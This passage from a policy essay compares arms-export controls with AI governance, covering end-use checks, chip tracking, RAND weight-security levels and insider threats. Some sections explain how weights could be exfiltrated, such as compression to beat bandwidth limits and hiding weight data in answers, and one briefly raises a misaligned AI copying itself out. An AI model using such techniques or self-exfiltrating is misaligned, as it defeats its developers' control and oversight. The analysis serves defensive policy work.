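One of those visits led Switzerland to stop arms exports to Lebanon in 2019. Switzerland had approved the sale of 40 guns for a Lebanese minister's bodyguards in 2016. When inspectors went to count them two years later, they could find only nine.

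Germany began a similar scheme for small arms in 2015 and made its first visit, to India, in 2017. Its early inspections found no missing weapons. That is weak evidence about German exports in general, because the scheme applied only to new sales, and buyers who had agreed to inspections knew they might be inspected. The scheme did not cover the rifles in Mexico, which had left Germany years earlier.

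### Whether checks deter

American officials expect their checks to deter misuse as well as detect it, but nobody seems to have measured the deterrent effect. When the State Department's inspector general looked into this in 2023, the department was testing new kinds of remote checks in Ukraine but had not planned to formally evaluate any of them.

If an embassy finds before a sale that the buyer does not exist, the State Department can refuse the licence, so the check works without having to deter anyone. Checks after delivery work only if the person tempted to divert a weapon fears the consequences of failing one. A storekeeper probably does, because his commander will ask him to explain any missiles missing at the next count. A government that deliberately passes weapons to an ally has less to fear, because few American investigations reach a conclusion. Switzerland could punish Lebanon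 easily because Lebanon was a small customer.

The checks also almost entirely miss recipients' use of weapons for forbidden purposes. GAO found in 2022 that Golden Sentry was not designed to detect such misuse. An inspector can count an army's rifles without learning how the soldiers have used them.

### Hosted models: the developer sees the use

When a developer hosts its model, it has nothing to count at the customer's premises, but its logs can reveal misuse that no weapons inspector would see. The terms of service take the place of the end-user certificate, and the developer can check compliance continuously instead of once a year.

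AI companies also have counterparts to the early steps of a Blue Lantern check. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with an official identity document before they can use some of its models. Also in 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms in countries it does not serve, such as China. Blue Lantern likewise examines foreign arms companies when other foreign companies buy them.

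False identities are the weak point of end-user checks. Blue Lantern staff can visit an address, but they do so for only a few hundred sales a year. Anthropic would have needed 24,000 visits to check the fraudulent accounts on its service that way, and a determined customer can borrow or buy identity documents. Close vetting is realistic only where there are few customers, such as the roughly 100 organisations that the US government approved for Mythos 5 in June 2026.

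Usage logs can also mislead, because customers can lie in what they type. The spies whom Anthropic caught in 2025 had claimed to be doing defensive testing. Some business customers also negotiate contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their requests, often for good reasons such as medical or legal confidentiality. An inspector can count missiles without reading the army's letters, but a developer checking for misuse has to read, or have a program read, what its customers are working on. Customers' willingness to accept this probably limits hosted checks more than the technology does.

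A developer loses little by closing one account among millions. Closing a very large customer's account would be harder, because the developer would be in the same position as a government that wants to keep an ally.

### Weights on a customer's machines: why counting fails

A developer that installs a model on a customer's own computers usually loses access to the logs and has to rely on inspections. If a thief takes one of 100 numbered missiles from a depot, an inspector can discover the theft by checking the numbers. But a thief can copy a model's weight file and leave the original in place. The inspector's checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, would still match because copying the file doesn't alter it.

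| | Depot with 100 missiles | Depot with one weight file |
|---|---|---|
| **What the thief does** | Takes 3 missiles | Copies the file onto a drive |
| **Next count** | 97 missiles | 1 file, with the correct checksum |
| **What the inspector can conclude** | Which 3 are missing, and that they left since the last count | Nothing is wrong |
| **What is now outside** | 3 missiles | 1 copy, then as many as anyone cares to make |

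The arithmetic behind a serial-number count is simple:

items found = items delivered − items removed

If three of 100 missiles are missing, an inspector counts 97. Copying a weight file removes nothing, so an inspector who came every hour would still find one file. A database of weight files could therefore have no delinquent entries while copies were circulating widely.

The count would be useful in one case, when a customer is supposed to delete the file at the end of a contract. Even then, the inspector can confirm that the known copy is gone, but not that no other copies exist.

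An inspector who visits can still check whether the customer is who it claimed to be, whether the machines are where the contract requires them to be, and whether people outside the agreed group can log in. A missile inspector can tell from broken container seals that someone has tampered with a weapon that is still there. The nearest equivalent for a weight file is a record of every time someone read it, provided the thief could not edit the record.

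### AI chips: counting works again

Inspectors can count AI chips as they count missiles, because a chip taken by a smuggler will be missing from the count. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a registry that would give each advanced chip a unique identity, record every change of owner and support random audits. He notes that many steps of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods each have between six and 59 makers.

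Inspectors would not need to count every chip. If 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre have gone, and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is about:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 300 checks, this comes to 95 per cent, whether the centre is supposed to hold 10,000 chips or 100,000. But the inspector must choose the chips, and the operator must not have time to borrow replacements.

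The scale of smuggling is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. Both figures are based on incomplete evidence, such as traders' offers and sales documents.

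Prosecutors have brought larger cases since the Justice Department broke up the $160 million network. In March 2026 they charged three people connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. One of the three is a co-founder and board member. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses chip exports, includes the case in its *Annual Report to Congress*.

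The bureau made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, covering all kinds of civilian products with military uses, not only chips. It made 54 before granting a licence and 1,786 after shipment. Blue Lantern puts far more of its effort into checks before licensing, when a refusal can still stop the export. The report does not give the number of checks that went badly, so the two programmes' results cannot be compared. A 2025 law now requires the bureau to report on its checks to congressional committees every year, according to the law firm Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

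### Megaspeed and Nvidia's testimony

Sellers run their own checks, which can be slow to have any effect. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

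Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips for its data centres. Huang said he had learned in 2024 of an American investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later inspected the data centres, and Huang said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to have some of the boxes examined (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said he had not believed at the time that it was diverting chips.

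Refusal to cooperate was also the most common reason for an unfavourable Blue Lantern result. In Nvidia's case, a refusal was reason enough to stop further sales, but it did not show where the chips were, and the customer kept those already delivered. Nvidia also had reasons not to investigate too closely. Megaspeed was paying for the chips, and Huang had a personal relationship with one of its executives, which senators questioned him about. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang listed new compliance posts and a new board committee on export controls, but conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

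### Asking the chip where it is

A location check could replace some inspections. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds is no more than 400 kilometres away. One in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not answer in under 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip can never seem closer than it is. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, or another computer near the server could answer in its place. A chip that stays offline gives no reply, which is at least a reason to send an inspector.

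In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Its data could indicate which country a chip is in, and Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed it to help detect smuggling. But customers choose whether to run it, so it is of limited use against those who smuggle chips.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of check. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the draft allows inspections, written assurances from companies, or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster,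 a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which a chip would need a valid licence to run.

The choice between the methods matters because a written assurance is in effect an end-user certificate. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the version passed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March lets the Commerce Department choose the method and take up to a year to impose the requirement. The bill also describes inspections only as "periodic". Rehman argues that they should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be, because operators will otherwise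 move the evidence first. Megaspeed's boxes suggest that this worry is reasonable.

The Chip Security Act's fate depended on the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Senators were considering adding the Act and two other chip bills, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

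Even a perfect location check would not detect people getting around the controls by using chips remotely. In his opening statement at a 2026 hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass the check because they would be where their paperwork said they were. To find out who was using them, an inspector would need the data centre's customer records, and customers could give false names, as they can to the developer of a hosted model.

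## Guarding weapon stores and weight files

Inspectors who count missiles may discover a theft, but only the people who run the store can prevent one. Conflict Armament Research traced 12 per cent of its cases to poorly secured stores, and some of the losses it could not explain probably came from such stores too. AI developers have to protect their weight files in much the same way and have borrowed several methods from armies.

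### How armies guard weapons

Some of the strictest published rules concern MANPADS, the missiles that one person can carry and fire at an aircraft. In 2003 the Wassenaar members agreed to look for these storage conditions before exporting the missiles. Storekeepers should count the missiles at least once a month, watch the store day and night, and let nobody enter alone. Where the design permits, they should keep missiles and firing mechanisms in separate places, so that a thief who breaks into one store cannot get a complete weapon.

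Most of these rules force a thief to find an accomplice or break in twice. If one storekeeper in a hundred would steal, and each decides independently, only one random pair in 10,000 would consist of two willing thieves. Monthly counts limit how long a loss can go unnoticed.

Destroying surplus weapons leaves fewer weapons to guard. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated in 2008 that at least 76 million of the world's roughly 200 million military firearms were surplus. The United States says it has helped other governments destroy more than 40,000 portable anti-aircraft missiles (MANPADS) since 2003.

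Some evidence suggests that good storage reduces losses. The Associated Press found in 2021 that the American armed forces had lost at least 1,900 firearms to theft or carelessness during the 2010s. They own about 4.5 million, so the recorded loss was about 0.04 per cent over ten years, though the true figure is probably higher. In Iraq, GAO reported in 2007 that American commanders could not account for about 190,000 of the 355,000 rifles and pistols issued to Iraqi forces. Some of those weapons may have been missing only from the records, and Iraq was at war, so better storage explains only part of the difference.

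Storage rules depend on the people who apply them. In Albania in 1997, the collapse of pyramid investment schemes set off an uprising, soldiers deserted, and crowds took more than half a million weapons from the depots. International inspectors had sealed bunkers of high explosive at Al Qaqaa in Iraq, but nobody guarded the site properly after the 2003 invasion, and about 342 tonnes disappeared. Storage rules can also fail more slowly when guards go unpaid. The two-person rule relies on storekeepers deciding independently whether to steal, but a whole garrison that has gone months without wages shares the same motive. An AI company that was failing and laying off its engineers could face a similar risk of insider theft.

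### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of protecting weights uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024) that is based on interviews with about 30 experts in security and AI. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups, ranging from unrepaired software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, planted job applicants, armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets. Some are cheap, such as a 180-dollar USB cable that lets an attacker control a computer remotely.

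RAND then defined five security levels based on the attacker each should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Amateurs | Multifactor logins, access logs, basic encryption |
| **2** | Professional criminals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, central control of encryption keys |
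| **3** | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| **4** | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four layers |
| **5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

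Several of these measures resemble depot rules. Requiring several people's approval works like a two-person rule, and storing an encrypted file apart from its key is like storing a missile apart from its firing mechanism. RAND also advises developers to keep few copies and give few people access to them, for the same reason that armies destroy surplus rifles. Anthropic has moved partly the other way by promising to preserve the weights of its publicly released models after retiring them, though old models are less attractive to thieves.

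Strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. Encrypting the server that holds a model's weights well does little good if a forgotten copy of them sits on a less secure server.

The experts agreed about the lower levels and disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top state operations. On staff access, some said weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND judged level 5 impossible at the time of writing.

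### What developers and governments have in place

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must authorise access to the weights, staff computers run only approved programs, and a preliminary limit restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Its policy at the time covered basic insider risk but excluded insiders working for a foreign government. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the 2026 version, Anthropic now says its security must cover insiders, recommends that the whole industry guard against them up to and including the chief executive, and cites RAND's level 4.

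The companies have not reached that level. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 and found their systems highly vulnerable to state hackers (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). The ratings came from two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026), but they fit Anthropic's own account of which attackers its controls were meant to stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, also puts leading companies at roughly level 3.

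A task force that includes security staff from leading laboratories is preparing for level 5. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Developers would keep weights in "enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection, and each enclave would occupy a single building. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Buildings and specialised chips take years to develop, so preparation has to start well before that decision.

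The draft is mainly for models that a company uses internally, such as future systems that automate AI research, because a network without outside connections cannot serve the public.

Governments guard missile depots themselves but leave most of the protection of weights to companies. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models, and a 2025 California law makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law requires a particular RAND level. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility. There is a good economic reason for this, since a company's security also protects other people, and a company left alone will probably spend too little on it. *AI governance challenges part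 3*, from the European think tank CFG, proposes mandatory standards and audits, modelled partly on nuclear safety.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A thief needs a lorry to empty an arms depot, and guards can search a lorry. A weight file has no bulk, but a limit on outgoing data gives it something similar by making the file slow to remove:

time = file size in bits ÷ bits per second

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about six hours at one gigabit per second and about 26 days at 10 megabits per second.

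The extra time gives the defenders more chances to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a fixed probability *p* of detecting the thief each day. The chance that a theft lasting *T* days succeeds is then:

(1 − *p*)ᵀ

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 5 per cent chance of noticing a theft in progress on any given day. A six-hour theft would then succeed about 99 per cent of the time, and a 26-day theft about 26 per cent of the time.

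Thieves can respond by shrinking the file. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs well immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, and after repair it lost only 1.6 per cent on a general-knowledge test. The table applies the 1.15-bit figure, and their more speculative 0.1 bits, to the larger model.

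| Compressed to | File size | Time at 1 gigabit/s | Time at 10 megabits/s | Chance of success at the slower speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8 bits per parameter** | 2.8 terabytes | 6.2 hours | 26 days | 26% |
| **1.15 bits** | 0.4 terabytes | 54 minutes | 3.7 days | 83% |
| **0.1 bits** | 0.035 terabytes | 5 minutes | 7.8 hours | 98% |

The last two rows may be too pessimistic. When the researchers compressed a model with seven billion parameters to about 1.5 bits and gave it much less repair training, it scored 48.5 per cent on the same test, against about 70 per cent for the original. The 0.1-bit figure is based on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, not on a working repaired model. Still, a developer that wants 26 days of warning should not calculate its limit from the size of the uncompressed file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About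 AI Development* (2025) describes a theft time of ten hours as clearly inadequate.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits would obstruct customers. For text, a tight limit seems workable. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A 10-megabit-per-second connection can carry 108 gigabytes a day, enough for 3.6 million such users. The same connection could carry only about 100,000 one-megabyte images a day, so a popular service with pictures, voice or video would need a much looser limit.

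Text also compresses well, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, so developers could set tighter limits on it. The paper suggests that the strongest models might send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full reply for the customer.

A careful thief would hide pieces of the weight file inside answers to fake customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking outgoing answers for hidden weight data and blocking any message that does not match an incoming request.

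None of this stops someone from walking out with a drive in a pocket. The level 5 draft requires staff to move large files between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which creates more drives to guard. A limit on outgoing data also does nothing about misuse or distillation, because both rely on answers the developer sends deliberately.

### Insiders

RAND counted one certain case, and arguably two, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly. The first was LLaMA. The second was a Mistral model that, according to the company's chief executive, an employee of an early customer leaked in January 2024. In both cases the developer had apparently given the file to outsiders, so better security at its own offices would not have prevented the leak.

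The best-documented thefts by employees of AI companies involve know-how. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential information about Google's AI chips and supercomputers into a notes program on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. An earlier Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret about self-driving cars and received a presidential pardon the next year. A 10-megabit-per-second limit on outgoing data would do little to stop the theft of written notes, because a few thousand pages of plain text would pass through it in seconds.

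The alleged bugging at OpenAI was also aimed at know-how. On 30 September 2026 staff found a recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025 and is charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had seen no sign that the suspect had taken weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). Prosecutors later alleged that the engineer had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and said a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and son (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026).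 No court has yet tested these allegations.

Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across documents, code and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A two-person rule can protect a file, but not a training method that an engineer has already learned.

Contractors can abuse access to a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that Mythos was available for about two of them. Anthropic closed the route within 90 minutes of discovering it. The contractors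 took no weights, so there was no unusual outflow of data to detect.

Governments screen people who work with their most sensitive weapons, using police files and intelligence that private employers do not have. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting for AI staff but doubt that companies can do enough without government help. They also count a misaligned AI model as a possible insider, because it might try to copy itself out. They leave specific defences against this to a later version of their draft.

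### Stolen hacking tools

Governments have already lost digital weapons that, like weights, anyone can copy. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. A month later the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and the American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June the NotPetya attack, which the two governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, caused more than 10 billion dollars in damage, by RAND's estimate. Microsoft had issued a patch before both attacks.

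Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Investigators found that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home about 50 terabytes of data over two decades, enough for 17 copies of the 2.8-terabyte file. He received a nine-year sentence in 2019, but prosecutors did not accuse him of passing anything on. If an intelligence agency could fail to notice this for so long, an AI company at level 3 could too.

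The security company Symantec found that a China-linked group had used versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. If so, guarding the agency's computers would not have prevented the loss, much as guarding weights does not prevent distillation.

A later theft shows what a senior insider can do. Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its allies. He copied at least eight tools to a portable drive and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced to more than seven years in prison. The US Treasury said the broker had resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

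The tools' later users are harder to identify. In March 2026 Google described an iPhone hacking kit used by a suspected Russian espionage group against Ukrainians and later by Chinese criminals. TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported that former L3Harris employees recognised parts of it as Trenchant's work. That does not prove the kit came from Williams's sales, but a developer whose weights leaked should expect them to spread as this kit may have, from one government's supplier to a rival's spies and then to criminals.

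### Whether secrecy always fails

Some software engineers think guarding weights is futile. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, Muffett accepts that RAND's advice is good security practice but compares weights to the source code of the Unix operating system. AT&T, which owned Unix, supplied the code under strict licences to universities that needed it for research. People widely ignored the licences, copying and hoarding the code from about 1975 until about 1995, when Linux became a credible free replacement. Muffett concludes that developers should publish their work and compete by improving it faster than their rivals.

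Muffett also mentions encryption. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting messages, and copies soon reached other countries despite American export controls. Prosecutors investigated for about three years and dropped the case in 1996.

Linux and PGP don't show that theft is inevitable. Linux beat Unix because programmers wrote a replacement, and PGP spread because its author wanted people to have it. Both are more like Kimi K3, which Moonshot built and chose to publish, than like a stolen model. They support the narrower claim that a company cannot keep an ability to itself once others can build it. Famous leaks are also a biased sample, because nobody hears about source code that stayed secret.

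Unix also supports the case for delay, since about 20 years passed before a free replacement was ready. AI developers can expect much less time. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, perfect security for a released model would probably gain only about that much. The delay is still useful if defenders spend it repairing software, but it does not justify every burden of level 5 security. Stronger protection makes more sense for unreleased models that are further ahead, especially if they can speed up AI research, because a thief could use the months gained to build something better.

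## Technical limits built into what is transferred

Guards and inspectors can protect a weapon only while its lawful owner has it. After a capture, the most common diversion route in Conflict Armament Research's traced cases, the only controls left are those the maker built in. Some weapons contain parts that expire, some need spares that only the supplier makes, some are built to be less capable than the supplier's own, and a few have locks.

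### The Stinger's battery

Before firing a Stinger, a soldier inserts a battery and coolant unit into the launcher. The unit powers the missile before launch and cools the sensor that detects an aircraft's heat. The battery is inert until the soldier activates it, then runs for a few minutes at most and can't be reused, even if he never fires. According to Small Arms Survey's *Big Issue, Big Problem?* (2004), a Stinger goes into the field with three to five of these units, so a guerrilla with no resupply gets only a few attempts.

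The United States gave Afghan rebels about 1,000 Stingers from 1986, and between 200 and 600 were never recovered. Accounts differ on whether the missiles became unusable once their batteries died. StrategyPage, a military news site, wrote in 2002 that the battery units normally last a few years and the rocket motors 15, and that nobody would fire the old missiles. But in October 2001 the editor of Jane's Defence Weekly said that American officials had tested some recovered Stingers and found them still viable (Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s*).

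Estimates of battery life also differ widely. American government reports gave at least ten years, while the manufacturer, Eagle Picher, gave about 20 and expected more. When American troops arrived in 2001, a unit delivered in late 1986 would have been about 15 years old, past the government's minimum but within the manufacturer's estimate.

The accounts also conflict on whether a user can replace a dead unit. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times it was easy, while StrategyPage said a replacement was impossible to improvise. Both can be right, because the difficulty depends on the user's skills and resources. The CIA reportedly fitted new batteries to missiles it had bought back, and some of them worked. A guerrilla would have to build a unit that held the coolant and had the right voltage, start-up time and shape. When a rumour spread that Pakistani officials had given the Taliban new batteries,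 StrategyPage (2010) replied that other parts would have failed by then too, and that Pakistan had never shown it could refurbish the missiles.

An owner with a supply chain can reverse the ageing. In 2017 the US Army began fitting new motors, warheads and other parts to 2,594 of its Stingers to extend their service life by ten years (Jackson 2017, *Stinger maintenance work to increase service life, reliability*). It has since restored nearly 1,900 that it had classed as unserviceable, saving about 50,000 dollars on each compared with buying a new one (Militarnyi, *Stinger Missile Upgrade*).

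The best evidence that the leaked missiles stopped being a threat is that the Taliban rarely used any portable anti-aircraft missile in 20 years of war. Washington Monthly's *New Kabul Scare* (2021) quotes a former American special forces officer who remembered that the missiles collected after 2001 no longer worked because of age and poor maintenance. It also quotes Derrin Smith, who led international missions for the American task force on these weapons, as saying that even old Soviet missiles can stay deadly if nobody has opened their cases. Small Arms Survey thought the Afghan Stingers were near the end of their useful lives but had not reached it. It said that the weapons fired at an Israeli airliner in Kenya in 2002 dated from 1978, but its own account of that attack says that only the launchers were that old and the missiles were from 1993.

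The batteries probably reduced the number of usable Stingers year by year, but they did not disable all the missiles on a particular date. Their effect cannot be separated from those of the American buyback, poor storage, a shortage of trained users, and the habit of keeping Stingers as status symbols.

### Afghan aircraft without their mechanics

Withdrawing maintenance worked much faster. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) found that Afghan mechanics did at most 40 per cent of the maintenance on most of their air force's aircraft, and foreign contractors did the rest. The Afghans already did most of the maintenance on their Russian-made Mi-17 helicopters, and American advisers had expected them to do all of it by 2019. The United States then replaced the Mi-17s with more complex Black Hawks, partly because of Russia's annexation of Crimea. This delayed expected self-sufficiency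 until at least 2030.

The contractors left in the spring of 2021. The share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77 per cent in April and May to 39 per cent in June, according to *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021). The aircraft were also flying more missions as the Taliban advanced, so the loss of the contractors does not explain the whole drop. American inspectors had already warned that without contractors no type of aircraft would stay combat effective for more than a few months (Stars and Stripes' *Afghan air force won’t be combat effective 'within months' if advisers leave*).

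The limit mostly harmed the Afghan forces the United States wanted to help. Isolated bases ran out of ammunition, and wounded soldiers died because no helicopter could evacuate them.

The Taliban inherited the same problem and partly overcame it. They captured at least 16 Black Hawks, many of which American troops had disabled before leaving. Many observers expected any survivors to last a few months, but Oryx (2022), a site that counts military equipment from photographs, found at least six still in service more than a year later. In May 2025, a researcher identified restored ones by serial number and estimated that six to eight were flying (Militarnyi's *The Taliban have managed to restore some of the UH-60A Black Hawks*). About 40 pilots and technicians from the old air force returned to work for the Taliban. They take parts from wrecks because they cannot buy any (DefenseMirror's *Afghanistan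 Repairs 70 Aircraft, Helicopters Intentionally Damaged by U.S. Forces*).

The same researcher estimated that about 50 Taliban aircraft of all types could fly, according to RFE/RL's *Taliban Effort To Resurrect Afghan Air Force Runs Into Turbulence*. That compares with 131 before the collapse, though crews flew about a quarter of the old fleet out of the country. The Taliban had suffered at least five accidents and had not shown that they could use the aircraft in combat. Without a supplier, they have a small air force suited to transport and parades.

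Rifles are much easier than helicopters to keep working without the supplier's support, because local workshops can make rifle parts but not a Black Hawk's rotor gearbox. Small Arms Survey's *Global Development and Production of Self-loading Service Rifles* notes that rifles made in the 1930s and 1940s still turn up in modern war zones.

### Weaker export versions

The Abrams tanks that the United States sold to Iraq lacked the depleted-uranium armour of the American army's own. Islamic State captured some of the tanks in 2014, and American inspectors reported in 2018 that as many as nine had reached Iran-backed militias. The militias could not give Iran a sample of the best American armour from these tanks. The limit held because adding such armour requires the factory that makes it. The weaker armour also left Iraqi crews less protected in battle.

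A supplier can also remove a single function from a weapon. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range ATACMS missiles. No report has emerged of Ukraine defeating the modification, but this is weak evidence that the modification was hard to defeat, because Ukraine had no ATACMS missiles until the United States supplied them in 2023.

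Selling a limited export version of a product works only if the supplier removes the feature that matters. After the American chip controls of October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips but almost full computing speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them and wrote its software to work around the slow connections. By the time V3 came out, the US government had banned further H800 sales to China.

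### Locks and anti-tamper design

Anti-tamper measures include encrypted software, coatings that destroy a circuit when peeled off, and sensors that erase a device's memory when someone opens the case. The US Defense Department describes their purpose as preventing or delaying exploitation, and delay is the more realistic aim. In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact American RQ-170 stealth drone, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that closely resembled it. The United States has not disclosed what protection the RQ-170 carried, but whatever it carried evidently did not stop engineers from copying the drone's shape.

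Locks on guns have done no better. The German company Armatix made a pistol that would fire only near a special wristwatch. In 2017 a hacker who had bought one fired it without the watch, using about $15 worth of materials. American nuclear weapons have far stronger locks, which need a code and disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. Nobody is known to have defeated one, though as far as is known no thief has had a weapon to practise on.

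### Keeping the weights

Customers with hosted access depend entirely on the supplier. They never have the model itself, so they cannot take it apart to study it or salvage its parts. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, both stopped working for every customer at once, whereas the Taliban's Black Hawks are still flying. The shutdown also hurt lawful customers, as the contractors' departure had hurt Afghan soldiers.

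*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades proposed AI controls by how ready the technology is. It gives its highest grade to structured access, meaning controlled use by a limited set of users. Most of the alternatives below get its lowest grade, for technology without even a working prototype.

Tests of hosted models have mostly examined the safeguards on their answers. Fable 5's safeguards held up against universal jailbreaks in tests before launch, but not against a narrower jailbreak reported in June. The developer can fix such a flaw on its own servers the same day. It loses this advantage if someone steals the weights, because the limit depends entirely on the developer keeping them.

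### Encrypted weights and approved chips

A developer that must put a model on someone else's machines can encrypt the weights and control the key. The customer's chip first uses a secret that its manufacturer stored in it to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. The developer's server then sends the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, together with Intel and AMD processors, already offer a version of this, known as confidential computing.

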